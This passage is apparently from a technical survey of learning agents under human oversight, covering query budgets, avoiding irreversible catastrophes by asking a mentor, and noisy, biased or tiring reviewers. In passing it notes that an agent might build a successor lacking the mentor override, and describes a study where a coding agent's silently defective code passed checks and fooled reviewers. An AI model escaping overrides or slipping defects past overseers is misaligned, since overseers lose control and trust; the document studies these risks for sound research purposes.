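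Checking for a gap is harder, because distinguishing a gap of $\Delta$ from no gap takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ answers, as in the two-world argument. For $\Delta = 0.01$ that is about 10,000 answers, so the check can use up most of the queries it was supposed to save.

An operator can measure some kinds of structure, such as how often the policies disagree or whether embeddings form clusters, without any labels. *Budgeted Online Active Learning with Expert Advice and Episodic Priors* (Goebel, Solow and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between prediction models to schedule measurements of grapevines' cold hardiness, which growers can take only two to five times per season. The method divides the season into one period per measurement. Weather records from past years show how much the models usually disagree in each period, which helps decide whether to measure now or wait for a more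 informative day. In the paper's experiments, this worked better than both evenly spaced measurements and methods that ignored past seasons.

Past data can't show that a structure will persist, so the filter should keep querying occasionally. Suppose that 0.5% of items should be blocked but lie in the middle of a region that should otherwise pass. Once the hull has closed around them, the hull rule never queries them and makes up to 5,000 errors in a million items. If the filter also audits a random 1% of its decisions, an audit will catch the problem after about 100 such errors on average. Over the million items, the audits take about 10,000 queries, far more than the 55 that the hull rule needs in one dimension when its assumption is true.

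Castro and colleagues' algorithm has such audits built in. Because of the term $\eta/3$, it queries at least 0.25% of a million items with 1,000 policies, even if the policies agree completely. An operator who suspects that the data have some structure can add to the class policies based on it. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 policies raises the worst-case regret bound by only 5%, from about 1,860 to 1,950, and the filter queries fewer items if one of the new policies is clearly the best. However, the algorithm maintains the regret guarantee by querying more items when the data are difficult, and on a hard stream it may query most of them. A team that can answer only 10,000 queries would then reach its limit, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

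## When mistakes cannot be undone

The bounds so far allow an agent to make mistakes and recover from them later. A random audit that catches a problem after about 100 errors may be good enough for a content filter, but not for a surgical robot if any of those errors could kill a patient. For systems like this, the total risk over all rounds has to be small, and the agent can't learn by trial and error. It has to ask before it acts, and it needs a way to tell when an earlier answer still applies.

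### Why a vanishing average is not enough

Suppose a hospital system makes a million decisions about whether to give a drug, and makes 1,000 more mistakes than the best policy in its class. Its average regret is only 0.001. But if each mistake has a 1% chance of killing a patient, the chance that none of the 1,000 kills anyone is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. To keep the total added risk below 1%, the added risk per decision must average less than one in 100 million.

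Learning by trial and error also fails when mistakes cannot be undone. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example in which an agent earns a reward of 1 in every round as long as it takes action A. If it ever takes action B, it enters a trap, where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, A and B are swapped. An agent that has tried neither action can't tell the two environments apart. Whatever it does first, it has at least a 50% chance of falling into the trap in one of them, so its worst-case regret over $T$ rounds is about $T/2$ or more.

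Most theorems in reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming there are no traps, or that someone regularly resets the agent to its starting point. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed under such assumptions typically explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Payoffs as chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the sum of losses with the probability of getting through all $T$ rounds without a catastrophe. In round $t$ the agent sees an input $x_t$, which consists of $n$ numbers, such as a patient's measurements. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ causes no catastrophe in that round, provided none has happened before. The product of the payoffs is then the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. If $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action for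 input $x$, the regret is

$$R = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi(x_t)) \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,a_t).$$

A regret of 0.01 means that the agent is one percentage point more likely to cause a catastrophe than the mentor is. The aim is for total regret, not just average regret, to go to zero as the horizon $T$ grows. This is possible because the designer sets the agent's parameters for a particular $T$, and an agent built for a longer horizon takes smaller risks in each round.

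The agent never sees its payoffs, since nobody can observe the probability of a disaster that didn't happen. It learns only by asking the mentor, who shows the right action before the agent acts, as with best-action queries. A round with a query therefore adds no regret. However, the mentor may be imperfect. If the mentor is a doctor with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in each decision, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a million decisions is 63%, and an agent with zero regret is just as dangerous.

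To learn anything about inputs it hasn't asked about, the agent needs a link between situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization, which means that for any inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi(x'))\right| \;\le\; \kappa\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

The constant $\kappa$ limits how fast the added risk of reusing an answer grows with the distance between cases. If $\kappa = 1$ and two patients are 0.01 apart, treating one as the doctor treated the other adds at most one percentage point to the risk.

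### When asking ever more rarely leads to catastrophe

Even with this assumption, the agent may need constant supervision. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries is sublinear in $T$, the worst-case expected regret tends to 1. The agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the inputs are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

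The proof uses the following construction:

1. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into $S$ equal sections, and toss a coin for each section to decide which of two actions is right there. The right action always has payoff 1.
2. The wrong action also has payoff 1 at the edges of a section, but its payoff falls towards the middle, where it reaches $1-\kappa/(2S)$. The similarity assumption doesn't allow a steeper fall. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the right action can change freely from one section to the next.
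3. A query in one section reveals nothing about the others. Where the agent hasn't asked, it can only guess, and on average half of its guesses are wrong.

The number of sections $S$ has to grow faster than the number of queries $m$ but more slowly than $T$, which is possible whenever $m$ is sublinear. If $S$ is no larger than $m$, the agent can ask once in every section and make no mistakes. Mistakes do too little harm when $S$ is as large as $T$, because even an agent that was wrong in every round would survive with probability at least $(1-\kappa/2T)^T$, which is about 61% for $\kappa = 1$. Plaut and colleagues use roughly $\sqrt{mT}$ sections.

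For a million rounds, 10,000 queries and $\kappa = 1$, an adversary does better with 20,000 sections. The agent has to guess in at least half of them, so it makes about 250,000 wrong decisions, each with an average risk of one in 80,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-3.1}$, or less than 5%. With 100,000 queries and 200,000 sections, the risk of catastrophe is still about a quarter. In general, the chance of avoiding catastrophe with $m$ queries in $T$ rounds is about $e^{-\kappa T/(32m)}$, so the number of queries must grow in proportion to $T$ to keep the risk constant. The formal proof uses much cruder estimates and establishes a regret of only about 2% for 10,000 queries in a million rounds.

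The construction requires a policy class with infinite VC dimension. The mentor's policy can use either of the two actions in each section, regardless of its actions in the others. The class can therefore label one input from each section in every possible way, so its VC dimension is at least $S$, which must grow without limit as $T$ grows. If the VC dimension were fixed at 50, the adversary could build only 50 independent sections, and 50 queries would reveal the right action in all of them.

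### What a learnable policy class changes

Plaut and colleagues' positive theorem assumes that the agent knows a policy class that contains the mentor's policy. The class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the inputs are smoothed. With smoothed inputs, the adversary chooses a probability distribution for each input rather than the input itself, and can make no region more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. If $\sigma = 0.1$, the limit is ten times. Ordinary online learning is possible under the same conditions, so a mentor and the similarity assumption are enough to handle irreversible mistakes without stricter conditions on the policy class or inputs.

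The algorithm runs exponential weights with random queries, but adds a check before each decision. It looks for an earlier query within a radius $r$ of the current input in which the mentor took the action that the agent is about to take. If there is none, the agent asks. A wrong decision can then add at most $\kappa r$ to the risk, and the total is at most

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \;\le\; \kappa r \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of wrong decisions}].$$

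Regret is a difference of products, but this bound is a sum. If all factors are between 0 and 1, and each factor in the first product is at least as large as its counterpart in the second, then the difference between the products is at most the sum of the differences between corresponding factors.

A smaller radius makes each mistake less dangerous but requires more queries, because covering an $n$-dimensional space with balls of radius $r$ takes on the order of $1/r^n$ of them. With the parameters that Plaut and colleagues choose, and up to logarithmic factors, regret falls as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of queries grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Over a million rounds, and without constants or logarithms, this gives:

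| | $n = 1$ | $n = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 100,000 | 720,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 2 |
| Largest added risk per wrong decision | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
| Regret | 0.01 | 0.52 |

With ten measurements per patient, the agent asks about 72% of its decisions and may still be 52 percentage points more likely than the mentor to cause a catastrophe. The regret bound also contains the factors $\ln T$ (about 14), $\kappa$, $1/\sigma$ and the dimension of the class. For $n = 10$, these factors push the bound above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

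*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) obtains a better trade-off. The class contains the mentor's own policy, which always predicts the mentor correctly, so the number of wrong predictions falls to order $T/m$, the rate Helmbold and Panizza found when one policy is perfect. The new theorem gives regret of order $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ with $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ queries. At a million rounds, that is a regret of 0.03 with 31,600 queries for $n = 1$, and 0.53 with 534,000 queries for $n = 10$.

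These exponents come from one particular choice of parameters. If the agent instead divides its $m$ queries evenly between random checks and unfamiliar inputs, the general form of the theorem gives a regret of order

$$\frac{\kappa\,T}{m^{1+1/n}}.$$

For $n = 1$ and 100,000 queries, this is 0.0001 instead of 0.01. The expression drops below 1 only when $m$ exceeds $T^{n/(n+1)}$, which is 1,000 queries for $n = 1$ and 285,000 for $n = 10$.

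One result in the 2024 paper has constants small enough for planning. It holds even if an adversary chooses every input, provided the mentor's policy divides a line into at most $k$ segments, with one action in each. The agent divides the line into short intervals and asks the mentor once in each. When an interval has received many inputs, the agent splits it in half and asks again. For inputs between 0 and 1 and any number $g$, the agent makes at most $5g$ queries and has regret at most $2\kappa kT/g^2$. A threshold policy has two segments, so with $\kappa = 1$ and a million rounds, 100,000 queries keep the added risk of catastrophe to at most 1%.

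In ordinary online learning, thresholds are unlearnable when an adversary chooses the inputs. Here the adversary can still force errors, but they do little harm because, under the similarity assumption, both actions are almost equally safe near the point where the mentor switches between them.

### No matching lower bounds

All of these rates are upper bounds, and neither paper proves matching lower bounds for learnable classes. The impossibility theorem doesn't provide them, since it relies on a class whose richness grows with $T$. An agent that queries a human on 720,000 out of a million decisions may therefore be asking far more often than necessary.

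If the mentor's policy is a threshold and the inputs are random, the hull rule of Réveillard and colleagues never makes a wrong decision and asks the mentor only about 55 times in a million rounds. It is unclear whether a finite VC dimension is always enough when an adversary chooses the inputs without smoothing, but the result for segments shows that it is enough for some classes, including thresholds.

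### Environments the agent can change for good

Surviving isn't the agent's only task, and its actions may affect which situations it meets later. In their second paper, Plaut and colleagues consider environments in which an action can make some states unreachable forever, and nobody resets the agent. The agent and the mentor start in the same state and then follow their own paths. Regret is the difference between their total rewards. Some earlier work compares the two only on the path the agent took. By that measure, an agent in Kosoy's trap has no further regret, because every action there earns 0.

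The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns an algorithm for one problem into an algorithm for a harder one:

1. The first starts with an algorithm that needs an answer in every round. The agent queries with probability $m/T$ and shows the algorithm only the rounds with a query. If the algorithm's regret over $m$ rounds is at most $\rho(m)$, the agent's regret over $T$ rounds is at most $(T/m)\,\rho(m)$. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz had proved a similar result for a single algorithm.
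2. The second adds the check for familiar inputs. The agent follows the algorithm from the first step when a relevant earlier query is close enough, and otherwise asks the mentor. This multiplies the number of wrong predictions by $\kappa r$ and turns it into a bound on the risk of catastrophe.
3. The third leaves the algorithm unchanged. It shows that if the sum of added risks in the catastrophe model is at most $R$, the agent's regret in total reward is at most $(T+1)R$.

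The third step applies the similarity assumption to the environment's response. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a state at distance $r$, the probability of reaching any given set of next states changes by at most $\kappa r$. The sum of these changes limits how far the agent's path can drift from the mentor's, and drifting can lose at most 1 per round. The argument also relies on the agent never seeing payoffs. Its behaviour can't depend on them, so its guarantee holds for all permitted payoff functions at once, including the ones that describe this drift.

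Regret and queries are then both of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, which is about 31,600 for $n = 1$ and a million rounds. The factor of $\ln T$ raises the regret bound to about 440,000 out of a possible million. For $n = 10$, the bound exceeds a million. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their rates are barely sublinear in high dimensions and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start, so it doesn't have to cover the whole space with queries.

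### Finitely many states

Two earlier approaches allow irreversible actions but assume the environment has finitely many states. An agent can ask once in each of 1,000 states, but if states are described by continuous measurements, it may never meet exactly the same state twice.

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent starts with $N$ hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and an advisor. In each round, the agent either acts or delegates to the advisor, who acts in its place. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least some fixed chance of taking the best long-term action. An action is therefore safe if the advisor might take it. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. The agent discards hypotheses that become too unlikely. If the advisor would never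 take the next action under some remaining hypothesis, the agent delegates, because that action might be unsafe.

Kosoy discounts future rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per round, so the effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds. The regret bound is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$, and the bound on the number of delegations is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. For an effective horizon of a million rounds, these terms are about 31,600 and 32. But both bounds also contain a factor of $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses, this factor alone makes the regret bound larger than the horizon, and therefore meaningless, for horizons below $10^{18}$ rounds.

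Kosoy's agent can also outperform its advisor. Even an advisor who chooses among safe actions at random meets the conditions, and the agent still learns to act almost optimally. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent does about as well as its mentor.

Sublinear regret is impossible in general when actions are irreversible. *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) therefore lets the learner request outside information through roll-outs, which are trial runs from its current state. The regret bound depends on how much damage an irreversible action can do. In the worst case, as Plaut and colleagues point out, both the regret and the number of roll-outs are linear in $T$.

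### Abstaining when nobody can help

A mentor may be too slow or too expensive to consult. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that can abstain instead of consulting one. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while acting gives a reward that is at most 1 and can be arbitrarily negative. The agent knows that acting is beneficial for one type of input, placed at the origin, and the reward of acting changes by at most $\kappa$ per unit of distance.

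Liaw and Plaut first show why caution is necessary. Suppose the reward for acting on input $x$ is $1-\kappa\lVert x\rVert$, and inputs are so widely spread that their average distance from the origin is infinite. Then any agent that always acts in the first round has infinite expected regret. Standard bandit algorithms fail in this way because they begin by trying every action.

But caution can't help if all inputs are unfamiliar. Suppose every input lies at distance $T$ from the origin, and the reward for acting is either always 1 or always $1-\kappa T$. Acting once loses about $\kappa T$ in the second case, while never acting loses $T$ in the first. Regret therefore grows linearly with $T$ in one of the two cases.

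Their algorithm acts only within a distance of $\ln T$ from the origin, which is about 14 for a million rounds. It divides this region into small cubes and stops acting in a cube once the evidence shows that acting there does harm. Its regret is of order

$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} \;+\; T\cdot\Pr\left[\lVert x\rVert \ge \ln T\right].$$

For $n = 1$ and a million rounds, the first term is about 1.9 million, ignoring constants. An agent that always abstains has regret of at most one million, so the theorem is informative only for longer horizons. The theorem also assumes that the inputs are random draws from a fixed distribution and that the agent knows $\kappa$ and the noise level.

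The agent still learns from its own mistakes, and a single one can lose up to about $14\kappa$. Liaw and Plaut note that any single error in their model becomes tolerable over a long enough horizon, so the model doesn't cover permanent traps. Abstaining also has to be safe, and it isn't for a car at motorway speed.

### Deferring when something new happens

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use mentors again but don't need a measure of distance between inputs. Their agent has a universal prior, which gives some probability to every computable environment and more to simpler ones. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also allows for a reward of $-B$, where $B$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent sees little to gain from trying anything new and a risk of receiving $-B$.

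A mentor takes over for safety whenever the agent's estimate of its future reward falls to −1 or lower. In round $t$, a mentor also takes over with probability $t^{-1/3}$ for a stretch of rounds, so that the agent can learn from the mentor's strategy. Over $T$ rounds, these random stretches take up about $T^{2/3}$ rounds, or 10,000 in a million, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. The expected number of rounds with a safety takeover stays below a fixed limit however long the agent runs. In all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ rounds, the agent's prospects are at least close to the best mentor's.

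The safety theorem concerns events that a short computer program can recognise. If the program is $K$ bits long and $B$ is at least $2^{K+C}$ for some constant $C$, the agent's own policy never causes the event before a mentor has caused it. This is because the universal prior gives a weight of about $2^{-K}$ to a world in which rewards turn to $-B$ as soon as the event happens. If $B$ is large enough, the expected loss leads the agent to avoid the event.

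For an event that takes 100 bits to describe, this safety requires $B$ to be at least $10^{30}$. The bound on the number of safety takeovers is proportional to $B$, so over any realistic horizon the bound no longer shows that the agent rarely defers. The actual number of takeovers may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't prove that.

Ebtekar and Cohen list further limits. No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly. The agent avoids harmless new events along with harmful ones, so it can't achieve a result recognisably beyond its mentors. The mentors have to act safely even in situations the agent has created. The agent might also build a successor that lacks the override, and a mentor might be unable to stop that successor.

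### How much the similarity assumption carries

One objection to Plaut and colleagues' results is that they depend mostly on the similarity assumption. Their bound multiplies the number of wrong decisions by $\kappa r$, so mistakes close to an earlier query are nearly harmless by assumption.

A counterexample in the 2024 paper shows how much the risk of catastrophe depends on the similarity assumption. The mentor takes action 1 on one short interval and action 0 everywhere else. Inputs are random, and the class of intervals has a VC dimension of only 2. Without the assumption, a single wrong decision can cause a catastrophe. Suppose the interval is one of 100,000 equal sections and the agent has 10,000 queries. The agent then has at most a 10% chance of finding the right section. About 10 of a million inputs fall into that section, so if the agent hasn't found it, a catastrophe is almost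 certain. With the assumption and $\kappa = 1$, the same 10 mistakes add at most 0.005 percentage points to the risk.

Plaut and colleagues reply that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, as the counterexample shows. They also argue that people learn by transferring knowledge between similar situations. Inputs can be any encoding of the agent's situation. The agent doesn't need to know the encoding or $\kappa$; it only has to measure how far an input is from the nearest relevant query. Their later paper gives the example of an X-ray, where spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a good encoding would place the two spots far apart.

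The first point is right in general, although the required assumption can take other forms. The hull rule relies on convex regions and random inputs, Kosoy on a finite list of hypotheses, and Ebtekar and Cohen on a universal prior. The argument about encodings is weaker, because an encoding that separates 3 mm from 3.1 mm already contains the fact that the agent was supposed to learn from the doctor. Plaut and colleagues concede that their algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect detector for unfamiliar inputs, and that building one remains a major open problem.

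Without such an encoding, $\kappa$ can be very large. If the risk rises by 50 percentage points over a distance of 0.001, $\kappa$ is at least 500. In the threshold example, the bound on queries for a 1% guarantee then increases from 100,000 to about 2.2 million. That is more than the number of rounds, so the agent might as well ask in every round.

An operator can look for such jumps by asking the mentor about pairs of nearby inputs. But if the mentor gives the same answer to both inputs in each of 3,000 random pairs, the operator can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one pair in 1,000 differs. Over a million decisions, the agent could still copy the wrong answer up to 1,000 times, and any of these mistakes might be fatal.

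## When the overseer errs, disagrees or tires

Almost all the bounds so far treat the overseer's answers as correct. Real reviewers misread posts, disagree with one another and lose concentration late in a shift. Random errors multiply the number of queries needed by a factor that an operator can calculate. Systematic errors are worse, because they can produce the same answers whatever the truth is, and then no number of queries is enough.

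### Random errors

Suppose the reviewer gives the wrong answer with probability $\rho$ on every item, independently of everything else. In world A of the fixed-budget proof, where the correct decision is "block" with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$, the filter now hears "block" with probability

$$(1-\rho)\left(\tfrac12+\varepsilon\right)+\rho\left(\tfrac12-\varepsilon\right) \;=\; \tfrac12+(1-2\rho)\,\varepsilon,$$

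and in world B with probability $1/2-(1-2\rho)\varepsilon$. The errors shrink the visible bias from $\varepsilon$ to $(1-2\rho)\varepsilon$. Since telling the worlds apart takes about one over the square of the visible bias, the number of answers grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\rho)^2}.$$

At $\rho = 0.3$ the visible bias is 40% of the true one, and the filter needs 6.25 times as many answers.

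The same factor is also enough. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains that a policy with a true error rate of $r$ disagrees with the reviewer at a rate of $\rho + (1-2\rho)r$. With $\rho = 0.3$, policies that err on 5% and 10% of items disagree with the reviewer on 32% and 34%. The better policy still looks better, but by 2 percentage points instead of 5. The filter can therefore run exponential weights on the answers as they come. Its regret measured against those answers obeys the old bound, and dividing by $1-2\rho$ turns this into a bound on true regret:

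$$\mathbb{E}[R] \;\le\; \frac{T}{1-2\rho}\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2m}}.$$

For 10,000 queries, a million items and 1,000 policies, an error rate of 30% raises the guarantee from 18,600 to about 46,500. The next table shows how many queries guarantee an average excess error of 1%:

| Reviewer's error rate | Factor | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 34,500 |
| 5% | 1.23 | 42,600 |
| 10% | 1.56 | 54,000 |
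| 20% | 2.78 | 95,900 |
| 30% | 6.25 | 216,000 |
| 40% | 25 | 863,000 |
| 45% | 100 | more than there are items |

*Adversarial Online Learning with noise* (Resler and Mansour, 2018) proves that when noisy answers arrive in every round, the minimax regret is of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}/(1-2\rho)$, and that the learner can achieve this without knowing $\rho$. The paper's lower bound assumes an error rate above 25% and at least 66 million actions, but the two-world calculation needs neither condition.

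A filter can become more accurate than the reviewer who trained it, because random errors average out over many items. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) proves this for a simple linear classifier and shows that no method can improve on the factor $1/(1-2\rho)^2$ in that setting.

Asking reviewers for single answers about different items is usually more efficient than having several vote on each item. At $\rho = 0.3$, the majority of three independent reviewers is wrong 21.6% of the time. Voting lowers the factor from 6.25 to 3.1, but each vote uses three answers, so the filter needs 9.3 times as many answers in total, rather than 6.25 times.

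Voting is necessary for algorithms that treat every answer as correct. The hull rule, for example, never queries again inside the region its stored answers cover, so one wrong answer can cause errors for the rest of the stream. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives the number of reviewers needed per item as order $\log(m/\delta)/(1-2\rho)^2$ for all $m$ majority votes to be correct with probability $1-\delta$. With an error rate of $\rho = 10\%$ and $m = 55$ queried items, 13 reviewers per item keep the chance of any wrong majority below 1%. The hull rule then needs 715 answers instead of 55.

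### Errors that cluster on some items

The factor applies only if errors are equally likely on every item. Resler and Mansour also study an error rate that varies between 0% and 50% from round to round. If the learner observes the current rate, it can ignore the least reliable answers, and regret is of order $T^{2/3}$. Otherwise, regret is linear in the worst case. A constant error rate of 25%, which is the same on average, would only double the regret.

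An example shows why clustered errors are so harmful. Suppose 20% of a million items are hard, and the reviewer guesses on those but is always right about the rest. The reviewer's overall error rate is then only 10%. Policy A errs only on 2% of the clear items (16,000 errors), and policy B errs only on 20% of the hard items (40,000 errors). Both disagree with the reviewer on about 100,000 hard items, since guesses match any policy half the time. But A also disagrees with the reviewer on the 16,000 clear items it gets wrong, so B looks better. Collecting more answers makes the filter more likely to choose B, which makes 24,000 more errors than A.

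This can't happen if some policy is perfect and the reviewer is right more often than wrong on every kind of item. Each error another policy makes then adds to its expected disagreement with the reviewer, so the perfect policy has the lowest expected disagreement. Diochnos shows that under these conditions, letting an adversary choose which of the randomly arising chances for error to use doesn't increase the number of examples needed for learning.

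### Errors that no number of queries can correct

Suppose 2% of a million messages are invoices from new senders, and reviewers pass every one of them. In world A, all these invoices are genuine. In world B, all are fraudulent, but the forgeries are too good for reviewers to notice. The reviewers' answers are the same in both worlds, so the filter blocks the same share of the 20,000 invoices in each. It therefore gets at least half of them wrong in one of the two worlds, as in a hopeless partial monitoring game.

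If forged invoices fool the reviewer, even a billion answers from that reviewer would not improve the filter. A second reviewer would help only if the forgeries didn't fool them too.

People who oversee AI agents often have blind spots of this kind. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent delivered either correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the available checks, or code that visibly failed them. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. An average error rate over all tasks would hide the difference between visible failures and silent defects.

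### Several imperfect reviewers

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, measure how far systematic error limits an agent that learns from comparisons. In each of $T$ episodes, $M$ sources, such as annotators, experts or automated evaluators, compare the agent's output with one from a fixed reference policy. Each source's probability of preferring the agent's output may deviate from an ideal overseer's. The imperfection budget $\omega$ limits the sum of each source's deviations over all episodes. If a source prefers the agent's output with probability 0.62 when the ideal is 0.60, that episode uses 0.02 of the source's budget.

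Regret is the total shortfall in the ideal overseer's probability of preferring the agent's output. Up to logarithmic factors, every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least order

$$\min\left(T,\; \max\left(\sqrt{T/M},\; \omega\right)\right).$$

The outer minimum is there because regret can't exceed 1 per episode. The term $\sqrt{T/M}$ comes from random variation in the answers. Averaging $M$ independent answers to the same comparison reduces that variation, so over a million episodes this term falls from 1,000 with one source to 100 with 100 sources.

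The proof for the term $\omega$ also uses two worlds with identical answers. The agent has two possible outputs, and the worlds differ in which one is better. The ideal overseer prefers the better output to the reference with probability $1/2+\omega/T$ and the other with probability 1/2. In both worlds, every source answers by tossing a fair coin. This deviates from the ideal by at most $\omega/T$ per episode, which stays within the budget. The agent learns nothing and picks the worse output half the time on average, so it loses $\omega/2$. With $\omega$ = 10,000, the loss is 5,000, and adding sources does not reduce it because they can also answer by coin toss.

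More reviewers therefore help only until $\sqrt{T/M}$ falls to $\omega$. With one source and a million episodes, the two are equal when the average deviation is 0.1 percentage points per comparison. A permanent bias adds to $\omega$ in every episode, so the bound grows linearly with $T$. The bound describes the worst case, in which all sources lean the same way. If their biases differ in direction, averaging can cancel some of them.

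Shi and colleagues also give an algorithm that gives less weight to episodes it is uncertain about. Its upper bound matches the lower bound in $T$, $M$ and $\omega$, up to logarithmic factors, if the agent already knows how its actions affect its environment. Otherwise the upper bound has an extra term of order $\sqrt T$. Adding more sources doesn't reduce this term, because they all judge the same episode. The algorithm needs an upper limit on $\omega$, and its guarantee no longer holds if the true value is higher.

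Pooling all the answers as if they were unbiased can be much worse. On some problems, it gives a regret of order $\omega\sqrt T$. For $\omega = 32$ and a million episodes, this is about 32,000, compared with a lower bound of 1,000 for a single source.

### When only rare items are informative

An overseer may also know something useful about only a small share of items. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers a learner whose answers are coin tosses except on a fraction $\alpha$ of cases, where they lean slightly towards one action. Two worlds differ in which action is better in those cases. If $\gamma$ is the average loss per item from using the policy for the wrong world, then after $n$ items every learner has a worst-case loss per item that exceeds the optimum by at least

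$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa(\varepsilon)}, \qquad \kappa(\varepsilon) = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{artanh}(2\varepsilon) \approx 8\varepsilon^2.$$

This is true only after two corrections to the paper's definitions. Gaikwad lets the overseer favour the better action with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$ in one world and $1/2-\varepsilon$ in the other. Because the better action also changes between the worlds, the answers have the same distribution in both, and no number of queries can tell the worlds apart. The proof works if the overseer favours the better action with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$ in both. The other correction is that $n$ must count the items that arrive, although the paper describes it as a limit on queries. The proof doesn't allow for a learner that recognises the informative items and uses every query on them.

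Suppose 1% of items are informative, the overseer judges 60% of those correctly ($\varepsilon = 0.1$), and each wrong decision on them has a loss of 1, so $\gamma = 0.01$. With these corrections, the bound after 1,000 items is 0.0011, or about 1,100 errors per million items. Getting below 100 errors per million takes at least 4,000 items.

For an upper bound, Gaikwad uses a majority vote over answers about informative items. In the example, 230 such answers are enough for the target of 100 errors per million. The number of human answers needed to collect them depends on what the agent knows:

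- With a flag that marks informative items before the agent asks, it needs 230 queries.
- If it can recognise informative items only after asking, it has to query about 23,000 items to find 230 of them.
- If it can never tell them apart and takes the majority of all answers, the coin tosses dilute the bias from 0.1 to 0.001. It then needs about 2.3 million answers.

The flag doesn't make informative items more common, so about 23,000 items still have to arrive. An imperfect flag would still work, but one that catches 80% of informative items and wrongly marks 5% of the others would raise the number of queries from 230 to about 1,650. The overseer's own confidence would probably make a poor flag, since the programmers who missed silent defects were often sure they were right.

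### How many audits a biased panel needs

If most reviewers share a blind spot, the agent needs some answers from a more reliable source. In *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) simulated an agent that saw 20 features of a situation and chose among five actions in each of 5,000 rounds. It received ratings from ten evaluators every round, and occasional audits revealed whether its action was good. Two evaluators were honest, three were honest in one half of the possible situations and inverted their ratings in the other half, and five gave top marks to everything.

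Agents that used the evaluators' ratings without audits had linear regret. Taking the median rating, a standard defence against outliers, did worse than ordinary learning because most of the evaluators were unreliable. Ghasemi and Crowley's algorithm used the audits to learn in which situations to trust each evaluator, and its regret levelled off near 100. It failed to learn this when fewer than about 1% of rounds were audited. Its performance improved steeply as that share rose to about 5%, then hardly changed.

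The simulation ran for 5,000 rounds, so audit rates of 1% and 5% meant 50 and 250 audits. The main term in the paper's upper bound on regret is $\sqrt{Td/p}$, where $p$ is the audit rate and $d$ measures how complicated the evaluators' pattern of honesty is. With $m = pT$ audits this equals $T\sqrt{d/m}$, the familiar rate for a fixed audit budget, so the average error depends on the number of audits rather than the share of rounds audited. The simulation therefore doesn't show that an operator with a million items needs 50,000 audits, or that auditing 5% of a short stream is enough.

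The simulation was also favourable to the algorithm. The audits were reliable, the evaluators never changed their behaviour, and a simple linear rule separated the situations where they lied from the rest. The simulation shows that an agent can learn from an honest minority under these conditions, but not how often real reviewers are biased in this way or how complicated their biases are.

Ghasemi and Crowley's proof that audits are necessary has a gap. The proof compares two worlds, but an agent could tell them apart because all evaluators give the same average ratings in one and a minority differs in the other. The conclusion still holds if the agent doesn't know whether the majority or the minority is honest, because the two groups can then swap roles without changing any rating.

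### Reviewers who disagree and tire

Reviewers may also disagree because a question has no clear answer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting files, and deliberately included many difficult ones. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as forbidden. A language model then labelled them in the role of three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. The majority label matched Turan's 74% of the time.

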